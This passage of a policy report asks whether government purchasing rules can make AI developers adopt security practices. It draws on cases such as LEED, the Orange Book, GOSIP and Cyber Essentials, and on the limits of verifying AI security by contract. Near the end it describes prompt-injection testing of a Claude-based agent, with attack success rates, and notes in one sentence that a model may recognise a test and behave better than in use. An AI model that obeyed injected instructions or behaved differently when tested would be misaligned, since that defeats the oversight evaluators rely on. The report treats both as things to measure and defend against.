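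Negotiating drafts would help test for lock-in. If delegates strike out a sentence because it conflicts with a domestic law passed since 2019, delay has made agreement harder in the way Newman feared. Objections that a sentence would help a rival or offend voters might have come up in earlier talks too. Governments rarely publish these drafts, but delegations often leak them.

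## Do government purchasing rules change what companies sell to everyone else?

Newman's spending recommendation depends on government contracts changing what companies sell to private customers. The evidence for this kind of spillover is mixed and comes mostly from outside AI. Economists have measured spillovers from green-building rules in California and from police contracts for facial recognition in China. In the 1980s and 1990s, the US government tried twice to change the computer market through its purchases and mostly failed. A British cybersecurity certificate has spread well beyond government contracts, though its effect on security is less certain.

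### Green buildings in California

Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED) is a rating scheme for buildings that the US Green Building Council, a nonprofit, started in 1998. A building earns points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up polluted land, and more points bring a higher grade. In the 2000s some California cities required LEED certification for their own buildings. Irvine, for example, decided in 2005 to require it for new public buildings of more than 5,000 square feet, but not for private developments.

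In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) examined whether private developers took up LEED anyway. Cities with these policies were larger, richer and greener than other cities, so in a simple comparison, existing differences would have looked like effects of the policies. They therefore matched them with cities that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered vehicles, a rough measure of residents' environmental preferences. After matching, the two groups also had similar incomes, education and numbers of solar installations. They excluded the state's four largest cities, which had no suitable match, and seven cities whose rules also covered private buildings.

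Simcoe and Toffel also studied cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did. The table gives the average gain for each year that a policy had been in place by 2008.

| | Cities with a policy | Neighboring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Cities compared | 26, against 180 similar ones | 80, against 291 similar ones |
| Additional private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 a year | 0.15 a year |
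| Additional professionals accredited in LEED | 9.2 a year | 0.7 a year |

The 2.1 additional private buildings are about 30 percent of the 7.4 that the average city in the comparison had registered by 2008. The 9.2 additional architects, contractors and other professionals are a 22 percent increase, though the statistical evidence for that figure is weaker. Cities' own registrations rose by 0.56 a year, so there were nearly four additional private buildings for every additional public one.

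Simcoe and Toffel tested several explanations. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger where residents already cared about the environment. If they had worked by making existing suppliers cut their prices, the effect should have been larger in small cities, where suppliers face less competition. Simcoe and Toffel found neither pattern. The remaining explanation is that cities broke a deadlock by giving architects their first clients for green buildings. Without such clients, architects have little reason to study for the LEED exam, and developers hesitate to plan green buildings until local architects know how to design them.

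To test this, Simcoe and Toffel looked at policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away. A policy that far away should not influence a local developer directly, but architects and contractors often work at that distance from their offices. Where more of these cities had policies, more local professionals held LEED accreditation and local developers registered more buildings. Each additional private registration also led about three more people in the same city to become accredited. A deadlock is possible only if both effects exist, but finding them does not prove that there was one.

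The main doubt is whether the policies caused the difference. A city council that adopts a green policy may also encourage developers in ways that no database records. The results from neighboring cities help here, because those councils had adopted nothing. But when Simcoe and Toffel compared cities before and after adoption, the gain in the 26 adopting cities was not statistically significant. In the neighboring cities, professionals had been qualifying faster than elsewhere even before the policy next door took effect. An earlier version of the study also gave a larger estimate, with LEED spreading nearly twice as fast in cities with policies, according to the NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*. (The NBER, or National Bureau of Economic Research, circulates economists' working papers.)

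Conditions in construction also favored government influence on the wider market. Federal, state and local governments accounted for 26 percent of spending on maintenance and repair construction. Certified buildings earned 3 to 5 percent higher rents, and LEED was just becoming the leading standard. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where the government buys little, owners gain little from meeting the standard, or the standards are already mature.

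### Police contracts and facial recognition in China

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese companies that sell facial recognition to public-security agencies such as the police. These contracts bring a company data as well as money, prestige and connections. In 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province hired a firm to provide a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images. A company that trains an algorithm on police video can reuse it, perhaps in software for shops that want to track customers across cameras.

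To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the money, the economists compared public-security contracts with each other. For each prefecture, a level of Chinese local government, they counted the high-resolution cameras per resident that officials had already bought. They called a contract "data-rich" if the prefecture was above the median when it awarded the contract and "data-scarce" if it was below. Both kinds bring a company payment and official approval, but data-rich contracts give it much more video.

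To illustrate the comparison, suppose companies with data-rich contracts go from 4 commercial products before the contract to 9 three years later, while companies with data-scarce contracts go from 4 to 7. The first group gains 5 products and the second gains 3, so the estimated effect of the data is 2 products. Beraja and colleagues' actual estimate was also about 2 additional commercial products over three years. The companies released more government software too, so the commercial products did not replace government ones.

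The economists identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms, of which 1,095 had won at least one government contract, and took their products from an official register of new software. Companies with data-rich contracts differed from the others in several ways, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. Access to capital, local connections and new commercial opportunities did not explain the gap either. The machine-learning model that sorted products by intended customer is a weaker point, because its median accuracy was only 72 percent. Random sorting errors would tend to hide a difference rather than create one, but they make the estimate less exact. The study also measured output by counting releases and major upgrades, so a failed product counted as much as a popular one.

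The economist Bombardini (2021), discussing an earlier draft in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, considered this study and a companion paper the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important spillovers on commercial AI. But the police were not steering companies toward safety. The study measured how much commercial software the companies released, not how well it resisted attack or whether it harmed anyone. Some of that software was made for watching shoppers.

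This spillover came from an asset the government supplied rather than a condition it imposed. In the United States, the budget office's limits on training with agency data now largely prevent this kind of spillover. The limits protect the public's data, but they also remove a benefit that might have attracted suppliers.

### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

In the 1970s the US Defense Department wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share without seeing each other's secrets. At first it paid contractors to develop them. Late in the decade it decided instead to publish security criteria, test commercial products against them and rely on customer demand to push manufacturers to improve security. The criteria appeared in August 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book. A center at the National Security Agency tested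 the products.

The Orange Book sorted products into classes. A C2 system had to control each user's access to files and keep a record of it. B1 added labels such as "secret", which the system enforced even if a user wanted to share a file. Classes B2, B3 and A1 required increasingly rigorous design. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recalls that officials expected manufacturers to pass C2 quickly, treat B1 as "training wheels" and then move up as customers bought the better products. Lipner had reviewed the criteria before publication and knew many of the people involved.

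Manufacturers cooperated, but soon had trouble with the evaluations. A 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a candidate for C2. In 1984 RACF received only C1, the class below, apparently because it did not ensure that a new file contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that ensuring this would slow the system too much. Other disputes were about wording. The book required controls on "named objects". Its writers understood this term from years of working together, but other people did the evaluations, and they argued with manufacturers over whether it covered, for instance, the channels that programs use to pass messages. Evaluators also demanded more design documents at the lower classes than the book seemed to require, so manufacturers hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not need.

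The center completed only two to four evaluations a year through 1991, but faster testing might not have saved the higher classes, because few customers wanted them. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, canceled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market, and IBM gave its B2 system away to a consulting firm. Businesses had no use for the labels, which could also make ordinary work very difficult. In a Navy experiment with military messages, a system built on the same security model was almost unusable. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) explains that even in the most rigorous designs, formal analysis could not make it practical to eliminate covert channels, which are indirect ways for one program to leak information to another.

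The center then set a less demanding goal. In 1987 a federal committee ordered agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the center promoted the goal as "C2 by '92". Lipner gives the number of evaluations before and after 1990.

| Class | Evaluations, 1984–1990 | Evaluations, 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 |
| B2 and above | 3 | 12 |

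Lipner thinks the table suggests that the initiative worked, but C2 evaluations rose only modestly, from 12 in seven years to 20 in eight. B1 evaluations rose more, partly because the same products were evaluated repeatedly. Evaluations across all classes peaked in 1994, two years after the target date.

Private customers got the features that C2 required because most large manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated instead of building a special version for the government. Those features are now common, though Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. They also may not have made anyone much safer. When independent researchers began to expose flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. By then manufacturers were also paying for separate American and European evaluations, a burden that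 led governments to create the Common Criteria, a shared international scheme.

### The network protocols that agencies had to buy

Computers can exchange data only if they follow the same protocols, which are rules for formatting and delivering it. Two families of protocols competed in the 1980s. International standards bodies were writing Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), and researchers funded by the Defense Department had developed TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. In September 1986, representatives of 19 US government organizations began coordinating their purchases of OSI products, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history. They produced the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), which specified the protocols agencies should buy.

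GOSIP was mandatory. The government adopted it in February 1989 and began to enforce it in August 1990, and it applied to all purchases of new networking products and to major upgrades, as *GOSIP Overview* explains. Less than five years later, NIST's *Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies* (1995) removed the requirement. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes federal computing standards.)

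OSI's main problem was that its rival, TCP/IP, already worked. When a panel began to review the policy, NIST acknowledged that companies sold fewer products for OSI than for TCP/IP. TCP/IP also had the lead inside the government that was trying to replace it. Many agencies were already running it, so an office that switched to OSI would have had more trouble reaching other offices, which is the lock-in that Arthur described.

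The rule also covered what agencies bought but not what they used, so an agency could buy OSI software to comply and keep running TCP/IP. Unnamed observers told Tech Monitor, a trade publication, that most of the OSI technology bought under government requirements "was simply left in its wrapping", though they gave no count. Agency heads could also waive federal standards of this kind, for example when compliance would interfere with the agency's mission.

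In January 1994 the network engineer Bradner (1994) described the panel's draft advice that agencies choose whichever protocols suited them best. Bradner noted that the people who had to make networks function had been "voting with their designs for quite a while". Many other governments had rules like GOSIP, and TCP/IP won anyway, so GOSIP's failure was not just a result of how the US government ran the program.

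Nobody ran a controlled comparison of markets with and without GOSIP, and OSI might have done even worse without it. But GOSIP was meant to establish a common standard, and the market settled on a different one. The government had helped create that standard by funding research, the other kind of spending Newman wanted to use. In this case, research funding did more to set a standard than purchasing rules did, although the researchers had also produced something people wanted to use.

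### Cyber Essentials in Britain

Britain launched the Cyber Essentials scheme in June 2014 and soon required it for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain technology products and services. To qualify, an organization needs five basic protections: firewalls, securely configured devices, control over who can use which accounts, defenses against malicious software, and prompt security updates. At the standard level, it completes a questionnaire, which a board member signs and an outside body reviews. This is somewhat stronger than an attestation, but nobody tests the organization's computers unless it pays for the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus. Organizations must renew their certificates every year.

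A consultancy evaluated the scheme for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The resulting *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) reports that certifications rose from 500 a month in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024. They totaled 46,245 in the year to June 2026, according to *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), a compilation of official data by the security firm CyberSmart. Large employers' certificates equaled about 52 percent of the number of such employers, but the figure was only 1.4 percent for businesses with fewer than ten staff. Some organizations hold several certificates for different networks, so the true shares of certified businesses are probably lower.

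Organizations give a reason when they apply. The table adds up CyberSmart's quarterly figures for the most common ones.

| Main reason given | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A government contract required it | 4,352 | 5,291 |
| A commercial contract required it | 4,161 | 5,736 |
| To give customers confidence | 10,219 | 18,301 |
| To improve security generally | 11,231 | 13,765 |
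| All certificates, including other reasons | 32,933 | 46,147 |

Private contracts now account for more certificates than government contracts. Government requirements explain only about 7 percent of the growth between the two years, while the wish to reassure customers explains about 61 percent. This pattern would fit a government rule that made the certificate familiar, after which private buyers began to look for it. But growing fear of cyberattacks could have produced the same pattern, and the data include no similar country without the scheme to compare with Britain.

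Contracts appear more important in DSIT's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders, 35 percent of whom first became certified mainly because a contract required it. The evaluation's summary attributes this figure to government contracts, but the survey option did not specify whose contract. Fifteen percent of holders required their own suppliers to be certified and planned to continue, and a third were considering it. Among organizations that had never held a certificate, 23 percent said they were more likely to choose a supplier that had one. In 2026 the government added a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, whose signatories agree to require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains (DSIT, 2026).

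The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on uptake. The evaluation cites a 2015 study in which the five protections dealt with 99 percent of the internet-based weaknesses it examined. That supports the choice of protections but doesn't show how well certified companies maintain them. Insurance claims measure results more directly. The evaluation cites 80 percent fewer claims from certified organizations than from others with the same policy, and a UK government minister put the figure at 92 percent in a later speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. But careful organizations are probably more likely both to seek a certificate and to avoid attacks, so the scheme may account for only part of the difference.

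The survey could not establish whether certification improved security. Ninety-seven percent of certificate holders felt protected against a common attack, but so did 92 percent of organizations that had never been certified, and the evaluators suspected overconfidence. Only 8 percent of holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, and most found it too difficult to judge. Some called certification a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out that the government was praising the scheme while cyberattacks in Britain were at record highs. That is weak evidence against the scheme, since attacks might have done even more damage without it.

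### How far the same conditions hold for AI models

Government purchasing rules spilled over most easily into private sales when suppliers used the same product or skill for both. An architect who had learned LEED for a city hall could apply it to an office block, and computer makers sold the same operating system to everyone. Extending the practice to all customers cost these suppliers less than keeping two versions.

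Developers of many leading AI models are in a similar position because they run the models on their own servers. Better protection for the weights on those servers covers every customer at once. It would also work without agencies installing anything, whereas they could buy OSI software and leave it unopened.

Hosting a model centrally does less to spread safeguards against harmful use. A developer can run the same weights with strict filters for one customer and looser filters for another, so a filter that the government requires may apply only to the government's version. And a developer that publishes its weights cannot guard or update other people's copies.

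Private customers also have to want the requirement, or at least not mind it. LEED brought building owners higher rents. The Orange Book's C2 features rarely got in users' way, but its labels did. Most customers would never notice better protection of model weights, so they would have little reason to resist it or pay for it. They have a stronger interest in AI agents that attackers cannot easily hijack. Controls that slow a model down or make it refuse ordinary requests would probably be as unwelcome as the labels were.

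A purchasing rule for AI would come at a better time than GOSIP did, because no standard for securing AI models has a lead close to the one TCP/IP had in 1990. A large buyer could still influence which standard companies adopt. But the officials behind GOSIP had good reason to think they were backing the future standard, since international bodies and other governments supported it too. They could have guarded against being wrong by specifying only the result they wanted. A rule that agencies' computers must be able to exchange mail and files would have worked with either family of protocols. A government could similarly require that no single employee be able to copy an AI model's weights, and let the developer choose the method.

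Frequent updates are the biggest difficulty. Suppose an evaluation takes nine months and a developer replaces its model every four months. By the time the certificate arrives, the evaluated model is two versions old. Cyber Essentials largely avoids this problem because it certifies an organization and requires renewal every year. That approach would suit the protection of model weights, since a developer's staff rules and data centers change more slowly than its models. Annual certification would be too slow for testing whether a model helps people plan cyberattacks, because any update could change the result. A buyer would need a test that it could repeat within days.

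An evaluation has to measure the right thing as well as be fast. Orange Book evaluators looked for features and documents, so manufacturers supplied them, but their products resisted attack no better than others. Requiring AI developers to submit a security plan could similarly produce many plans that do little to improve security. Hiring skilled attackers to try to steal the weights would cost more but reveal more. Simcoe and Toffel also warn that a sharp passing threshold may lead suppliers that would have gone further to stop just above it.

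The buyers in these cases had different kinds of influence over their suppliers. Governments were major customers in construction, but too few agencies wanted products rated in the Orange Book's higher classes to keep them on the market. Chinese police had street video that companies could not easily get elsewhere, so the police's influence did not depend on spending alone. A government that makes up only a small share of AI sales might also be able to offer developers something besides money, such as classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services break into networks.

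## How much bargaining power do governments have over AI companies?

Governments account for a small share of the leading AI developers' sales, and that share has probably shrunk because private demand has grown so fast. They still have more influence than their spending alone would give them, because developers also want classified work and a good reputation with private buyers, and depend on cloud companies that do a lot of government business.

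### Government's share of revenue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and had to publish its accounts. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. No customer provided more than 10 percent of this revenue, so no single agency can have bought more than that directly. But agencies also buy Claude through cloud companies, and those purchases may be attributed to the cloud company.

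Better figures for government come from Anthropic's March 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon for blacklisting it, in which the company's executives told the court what it stood to lose. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue expected from the public sector in 2026, and more than $150 million tied to existing and expected Defense Department contracts. The table compares these sums with Anthropic's total revenue, assuming its fourth-quarter revenue in 2026 equals its third-quarter revenue.

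| | Share of 2025 revenue ($4.6 billion) | Share of 2026 revenue (about $50 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected public-sector revenue, $500 million | 11% | 1.0% |
| Expected Defense Department revenue, $150 million | 3.3% | 0.3% |

Both sums are minimums, and Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone. The executives had a reason to make the losses look large, since they were asking a court for help. They also made their estimates before most of the year's growth, and government sales may have exceeded them. But even if the true public-sector figure were three times the estimate, governments would provide only about 3 percent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue.

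The best-known federal AI contracts are small compared with the companies' revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though it can spend far less. Anthropic brought in $200 million every 16 days on average in 2025, and about every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. It could therefore easily absorb the direct loss when the Trump administration canceled its agreement, which *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026) valued at the full $200 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the full amount would have added less than 0.1% to its 2024 revenue of $350 billion.

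Advocates of setting standards through purchasing often cite the OECD's estimate that public procurement equals about 13 percent of GDP in its member countries. If governments accounted for the same share of Anthropic's revenue, they would have provided about $4.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than ten times what the executives' estimate implies for that period. The OECD figure includes roads, medicines, school meals and fighter jets, of which governments are often the main buyers. It also combines spending by thousands of ministries, cities and hospitals that rarely ask suppliers for the same thing.

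### What a small share can still buy

A supplier weighs the cost of meeting a condition against the profit from the contract, so even a small share of a very large company's sales can pay for substantial security. Sacra puts Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin at 15 percent, excluding stock-based pay and charitable gifts, though the company made a loss by standard accounting. At that margin, $500 million in annual public-sector sales would produce about $75 million in operating profit, so it would be worth spending $20 million a year to meet a requirement to guard model weights.

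Governments have much less power to win contract conditions that drive away private customers. If such a condition cost Anthropic just 1 percent of its other sales, the company would lose about as much as it earns from the entire public sector. Strict rules against harmful use could easily cost that much. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, at least four times the public sector's expected share. If a government required Anthropic to remove all of these customers, the company would lose far more revenue than the government's contracts provide. Government purchasing is therefore more effective at getting companies to protect AI systems than at getting them to prevent misuse.

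These calculations assume the company cares only about this year's profit. Anthropic's head of public sector projected that government business would reach multiple billions of dollars within five years, which would make a costly condition easier to accept now. The company's owners also have limited power to insist on profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors, and the founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The company might therefore adopt a safeguard that loses money, or refuse a profitable contract on principle.

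### The dollar deals

In August 2025, the GSA announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency. xAI followed in September with a price of 42 cents for 18 months.

An agency that pays only a dollar for an AI product has no bargaining power from threatening to stop paying. The company may even save money if the agency leaves, because it would no longer have to supply the computing power for the agency's use. The agency can still withhold a future contract at a normal price, along with whatever the company gains when federal employees get used to its product.

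An agency also becomes dependent on its AI supplier. Suppose an agency gives 10,000 employees a nearly free assistant, and after a year the supplier asks for $20 per person a month, the lower price Sacra lists for a Claude team subscription. The agency would then pay $2.4 million a year. A rival offers the same service for $1.5 million a year, but switching would cost a one-time $2 million for retraining staff, rebuilding tools and repeating the security review. Over two years, staying costs $4.8 million and switching costs $5 million, so the agency stays, despite the rival's lower annual price. The cost of switching would also make it hard to leave if the supplier refused to accept a security term.

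The Pentagon could not immediately replace Claude when it decided to switch AI suppliers, although the money involved was trivial to both sides. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) describes Claude as reportedly the only frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, on the department's classified systems. When Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that the military would stop using Claude "immediately", he also allowed six months to phase it out to avoid disrupting critical operations, as Fortune (2026) reported in March.

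The dollar deals could also have strengthened the government's position, because several rivals made similar offers within weeks. An agency that regularly uses two products can drop either one. Agencies also benefit from agreeing on the renewal price and security terms before employees start to rely on a product, when the supplier is most eager for the contract. GSA negotiated for the whole federal government, which made it about as strong as a civilian buyer of AI can be, but its most visible gain was a low price. Because the suppliers were paid almost nothing, GSA was in a weaker position to ask for costly safeguards too.

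### Influence that does not depend on the contract's value

Access to classified networks is scarce, and only governments can grant it. Anthropic advertises that it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks and has supported the military since June 2024. Developers have reason to accept strict security rules in return for access, partly because banks and hospitals can then see that demanding inspectors have examined the product. The government has the most bargaining power while several developers are waiting for access. When it has admitted only one developer's model, as with Claude, some of that power shifts to the developer.

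Damage to a company's reputation can affect far more money than a government contract does. After the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a dispute over limits on military use, the company's commercial chief told the court that this had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. More than 100 business customers asked how being associated with Anthropic would affect them. The finance chief thought the government's actions could cost the whole business several billion dollars in 2026, far more than the loss of Defense Department work alone. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in October the company was still warning investors that it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the litigation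 ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

Even so, quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $17.0 billion in the third quarter. It might have risen further without the dispute, but the government's label evidently did not stop private customers from buying the product. Labeling a company a "supply-chain risk" over a policy dispute may also make the label less useful, because buyers will worry less when they see it applied to a company with poor defenses.

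Government experts can help developers by sharing what they know about foreign spies and by checking models against classified information about weapons that no private laboratory has. When an office such as CAISI tests a model, the developer learns about flaws before an attacker finds them, and the government learns more about a model it might buy. But as long as testing is voluntary, a developer can stop cooperating when the findings become inconvenient. Officials would have more influence if agencies refused to buy untested models.

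Governments can also influence AI developers through cloud companies, which need government business more than the developers do. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts with a combined ceiling of $9 billion, 45 times the ceiling of one of its AI agreements. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic also runs its models on other companies' computers and has a hosting commitment with Google of at least $121.3 billion. It has sometimes wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply, so it would struggle to refuse a rule for protecting model weights if they all adopted it. But a cloud company can try to limit the rule to the data centers it reserves for government, in which case the rule would not protect the copies that other customers use.

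Governments can also put pressure on AI companies indirectly through defense contractors. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from contractors and others that depend on the Defense Department. Some of that risk came from uncertainty about the rule. Hegseth had said that defense contractors must cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Most legal experts thought the law did not allow this, according to Fortune. Anthropic argued that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On that reading, an aircraft maker could not use Claude to design a fighter for the Pentagon but could use it to design an airliner. A cautious contractor might stop using Claude for both, which would give the government more influence than the law does but would also penalize work unrelated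 to defense.

Governments also have powers besides purchasing. Fortune (2026) reported that an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026. An order like that can cut off sales to customers everywhere, while a canceled contract mostly ends sales to government. Developers negotiating with a purchasing office know that other officials in the same government have such powers, and may concede more than the contract is worth. Purchasing alone would not explain all of those concessions.

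### Seven American cities

Most public buyers don't have classified networks or a Commerce Department to give them bargaining power. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing or technology in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves, so they depended on vendors.

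Much of the AI these cities used never went through a full purchasing process. Employees could often buy a cheap subscription with a government card, without asking for competing offers or negotiating a contract. Free services and donated tools could also bypass the process. One city's generative AI trial cost $5. In another, purchases below a limit in the tens of thousands of dollars got little oversight, and an IT leader said it was hard even to see which ones departments had made. An employee there had used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to its maker. A free AI tool can leak as much information as an expensive one, but cities set these limits to concentrate on the riskiest purchases, assuming that risk rises with price.

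Cities acquired AI in two other ways that avoided negotiation. A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already signed, usually without adding its own terms. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already used. Some employees struggled to turn these features off because they were embedded in systems the city needed every day.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments acquire most AI outside the formal process, but nineteen interviews cannot establish a proportion. They found the cities through their own contacts, so the sample has too many large cities. They also did not interview vendors, who might have had good reasons for some refusals. Still, large cities probably have more staff and money than the average local government, so the typical small town is unlikely to be in a stronger bargaining position.

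Even when the cities asked questions, vendors often refused to answer, claiming the information was their intellectual property. City employees could not find out whether a vendor would train its models on city data, or how accurate a system was for different groups of residents. One city discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Another bought a gunshot detection system and had to invent its own measures of whether it worked, because the vendor supplied neither results nor advice.

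Some cities did reject AI products. One stopped paying for Zoom over concerns about its AI note-taker. An IT director, called Rebecca in the study, rejected a system after its vendor said that basic performance information was proprietary. Her city required approval from an AI reviewer. Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even though vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. A city can fix this without any change in the market by giving someone the authority to block purchases.

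The cities had more practice protecting systems than preventing harm. All seven had standard contract terms for technology, which set conditions such as minimum data security, and IT staff commonly checked whether software could resist a breach. The cities were less prepared to ask whether an AI system's answers were right. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might give residents false information.

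### Shared templates from San José

San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in late 2023 so that local governments could work together on AI purchasing, and hundreds of public agencies have since joined. Vendors use the coalition's AI FactSheet to report how they trained and tested a system and how well it performs. The coalition's standard addition to contracts requires vendors to plan for AI incidents, fix problems and let the government monitor and audit performance.

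The templates save each city from hiring lawyers and AI specialists to write its own. But sharing templates doesn't make the cities a single buyer. Most of the cities in the study planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them, so each customer could ask a vendor for different terms. Suppose 100 cities each spend $20,000 a year on the same product, for a total of $2 million. If only 30 insist on the right to audit, the vendor risks losing $600,000 a year by refusing, and less if it expects some of the 30 to give in. Cities would have more bargaining power if they all refused to waive the same short list of terms.

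So far, there is little sign that the templates have changed what vendors offer. Johnson and colleagues describe vendors that refused to complete FactSheets and some that were helpful, such as a drone company that disclosed where its system was inaccurate so that the city could avoid using it there. They did not compare vendors' contracts from before and after the templates appeared, and most cities were only beginning to use the templates. A better test would be to collect vendors' standard terms for local governments each year and check whether audit rights and incident plans start to appear for cities that never asked for them.

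Piggyback contracts can spread strong terms as easily as weak ones. If coalition members negotiated one contract with good security terms and opened it to others, a town with no AI expertise could buy through it and get those terms by default. Pooling demand across countries is harder because their laws and security interests differ.

### Which buyers can move which sellers

| Buyer | Seller | What the buyer can probably get |
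|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Leading AI developer | Protections that cost tens of millions of dollars a year or less and do not put off private customers |
| US Defense Department | Cloud companies and defense contractors | Stricter terms, some of which will also reach developers |
| One city | Leading AI developer | The developer's usual terms, or the chance to go without |
| Many cities with identical terms | Companies that sell mainly to local government | Test results, audit rights and help after incidents |

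The last row is the most promising for local governments. A company that makes gunshot detectors has few customers other than police forces and cities, so if those customers all ask for the same thing, it cannot replace them with banks. But cities that ask too much of small companies could be left with one supplier or none.

If such a company builds its product on a leading developer's model, its public customers can make it test the product and limit what the product can reach. They cannot make the company reveal how the developer guards the model's weights, because the company probably does not know. A federal requirement could fill that gap if agencies published which developers had met it. A town buying a benefits chatbot could then choose one built on a model that federal experts had already checked.

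## Which AI security practices can a contract require and a buyer check?

A government gains little from a security condition it cannot check, even if it has plenty of bargaining power. It cannot tell a supplier that meets the condition from one that only claims to, and the second has lower costs. Some AI security practices are much easier to check than others, and the table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest.

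| Practice | What a contract could require | Evidence of compliance | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and data handling | Access for named staff only, no training on agency data, deletion at the end | Access logs, system settings, an auditor's visit | Whether copies exist outside the logged systems |
| Incident notice | A report within a fixed number of hours | Times of the report and of the supplier's internal alerts | Incidents the supplier missed or hid |
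| Documentation | Sources of training data, test results, known weaknesses | The documents | Whether they are true |
| Protection of model weights | Encryption, few people with access, limits on outgoing data | Inspection and a staged theft | Whether a foreign intelligence service would succeed |
| Resistance to prompt injection | A maximum success rate for stated attacks | Repeated attacks on the system the agency will use | How it handles attacks nobody has invented yet |
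| Behavior under testing | Minimum results for accuracy and for refusing dangerous requests | Tests by the buyer or a government institute | Whether the model behaves the same way in use |

Auditors can check access controls because they leave records. If a contract lets only 12 named engineers open an agency's files, an auditor can compare the access log with the list of names. A ban on training with the agency's data is harder to check, because a log can't show that no training took place. The agency could plant invented records in its files, such as an employee with an unusual name, and later question the supplier's public model about them. It would be strong evidence of a violation if the model reproduced the name, but the agency would learn little if it didn't, since models do not repeat most of what they learn in training.

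A buyer can easily enforce a reporting deadline for the incidents a supplier reports. But a supplier with poor monitoring notices fewer intrusions, so it may have the fewest incidents on record. If the supplier consents in advance, an agency could have experts stage a harmless break-in and measure how long the supplier takes to report it.

For model weights, a contract could refer to a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, which lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security. Inspectors could check the encryption and count the people able to copy the weights, and hired attackers could try to steal them. If the attackers fail, the agency knows only that one team failed with the time and money it had, and a foreign intelligence service would have more of both.

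In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system reads, such as an email, to get the system to follow them. An agency can measure resistance by attacking the system, but the result depends on the tester's methods. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, described tests on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the strongest new attack the testers wrote succeeded 81 percent of the time. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. That model is long out of date, but a contract that sets a maximum success rate still has to specify which attacks count and how many attempts the tester gets.

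An attack that rarely works can still succeed if it is repeated, and showing that it rarely works takes many tests. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 emails will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs about 300 attempts with no successes, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Even then, the result covers only attacks like the ones the tester tried.

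Other tests of behavior have similar limits. A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

### What the technical standards add

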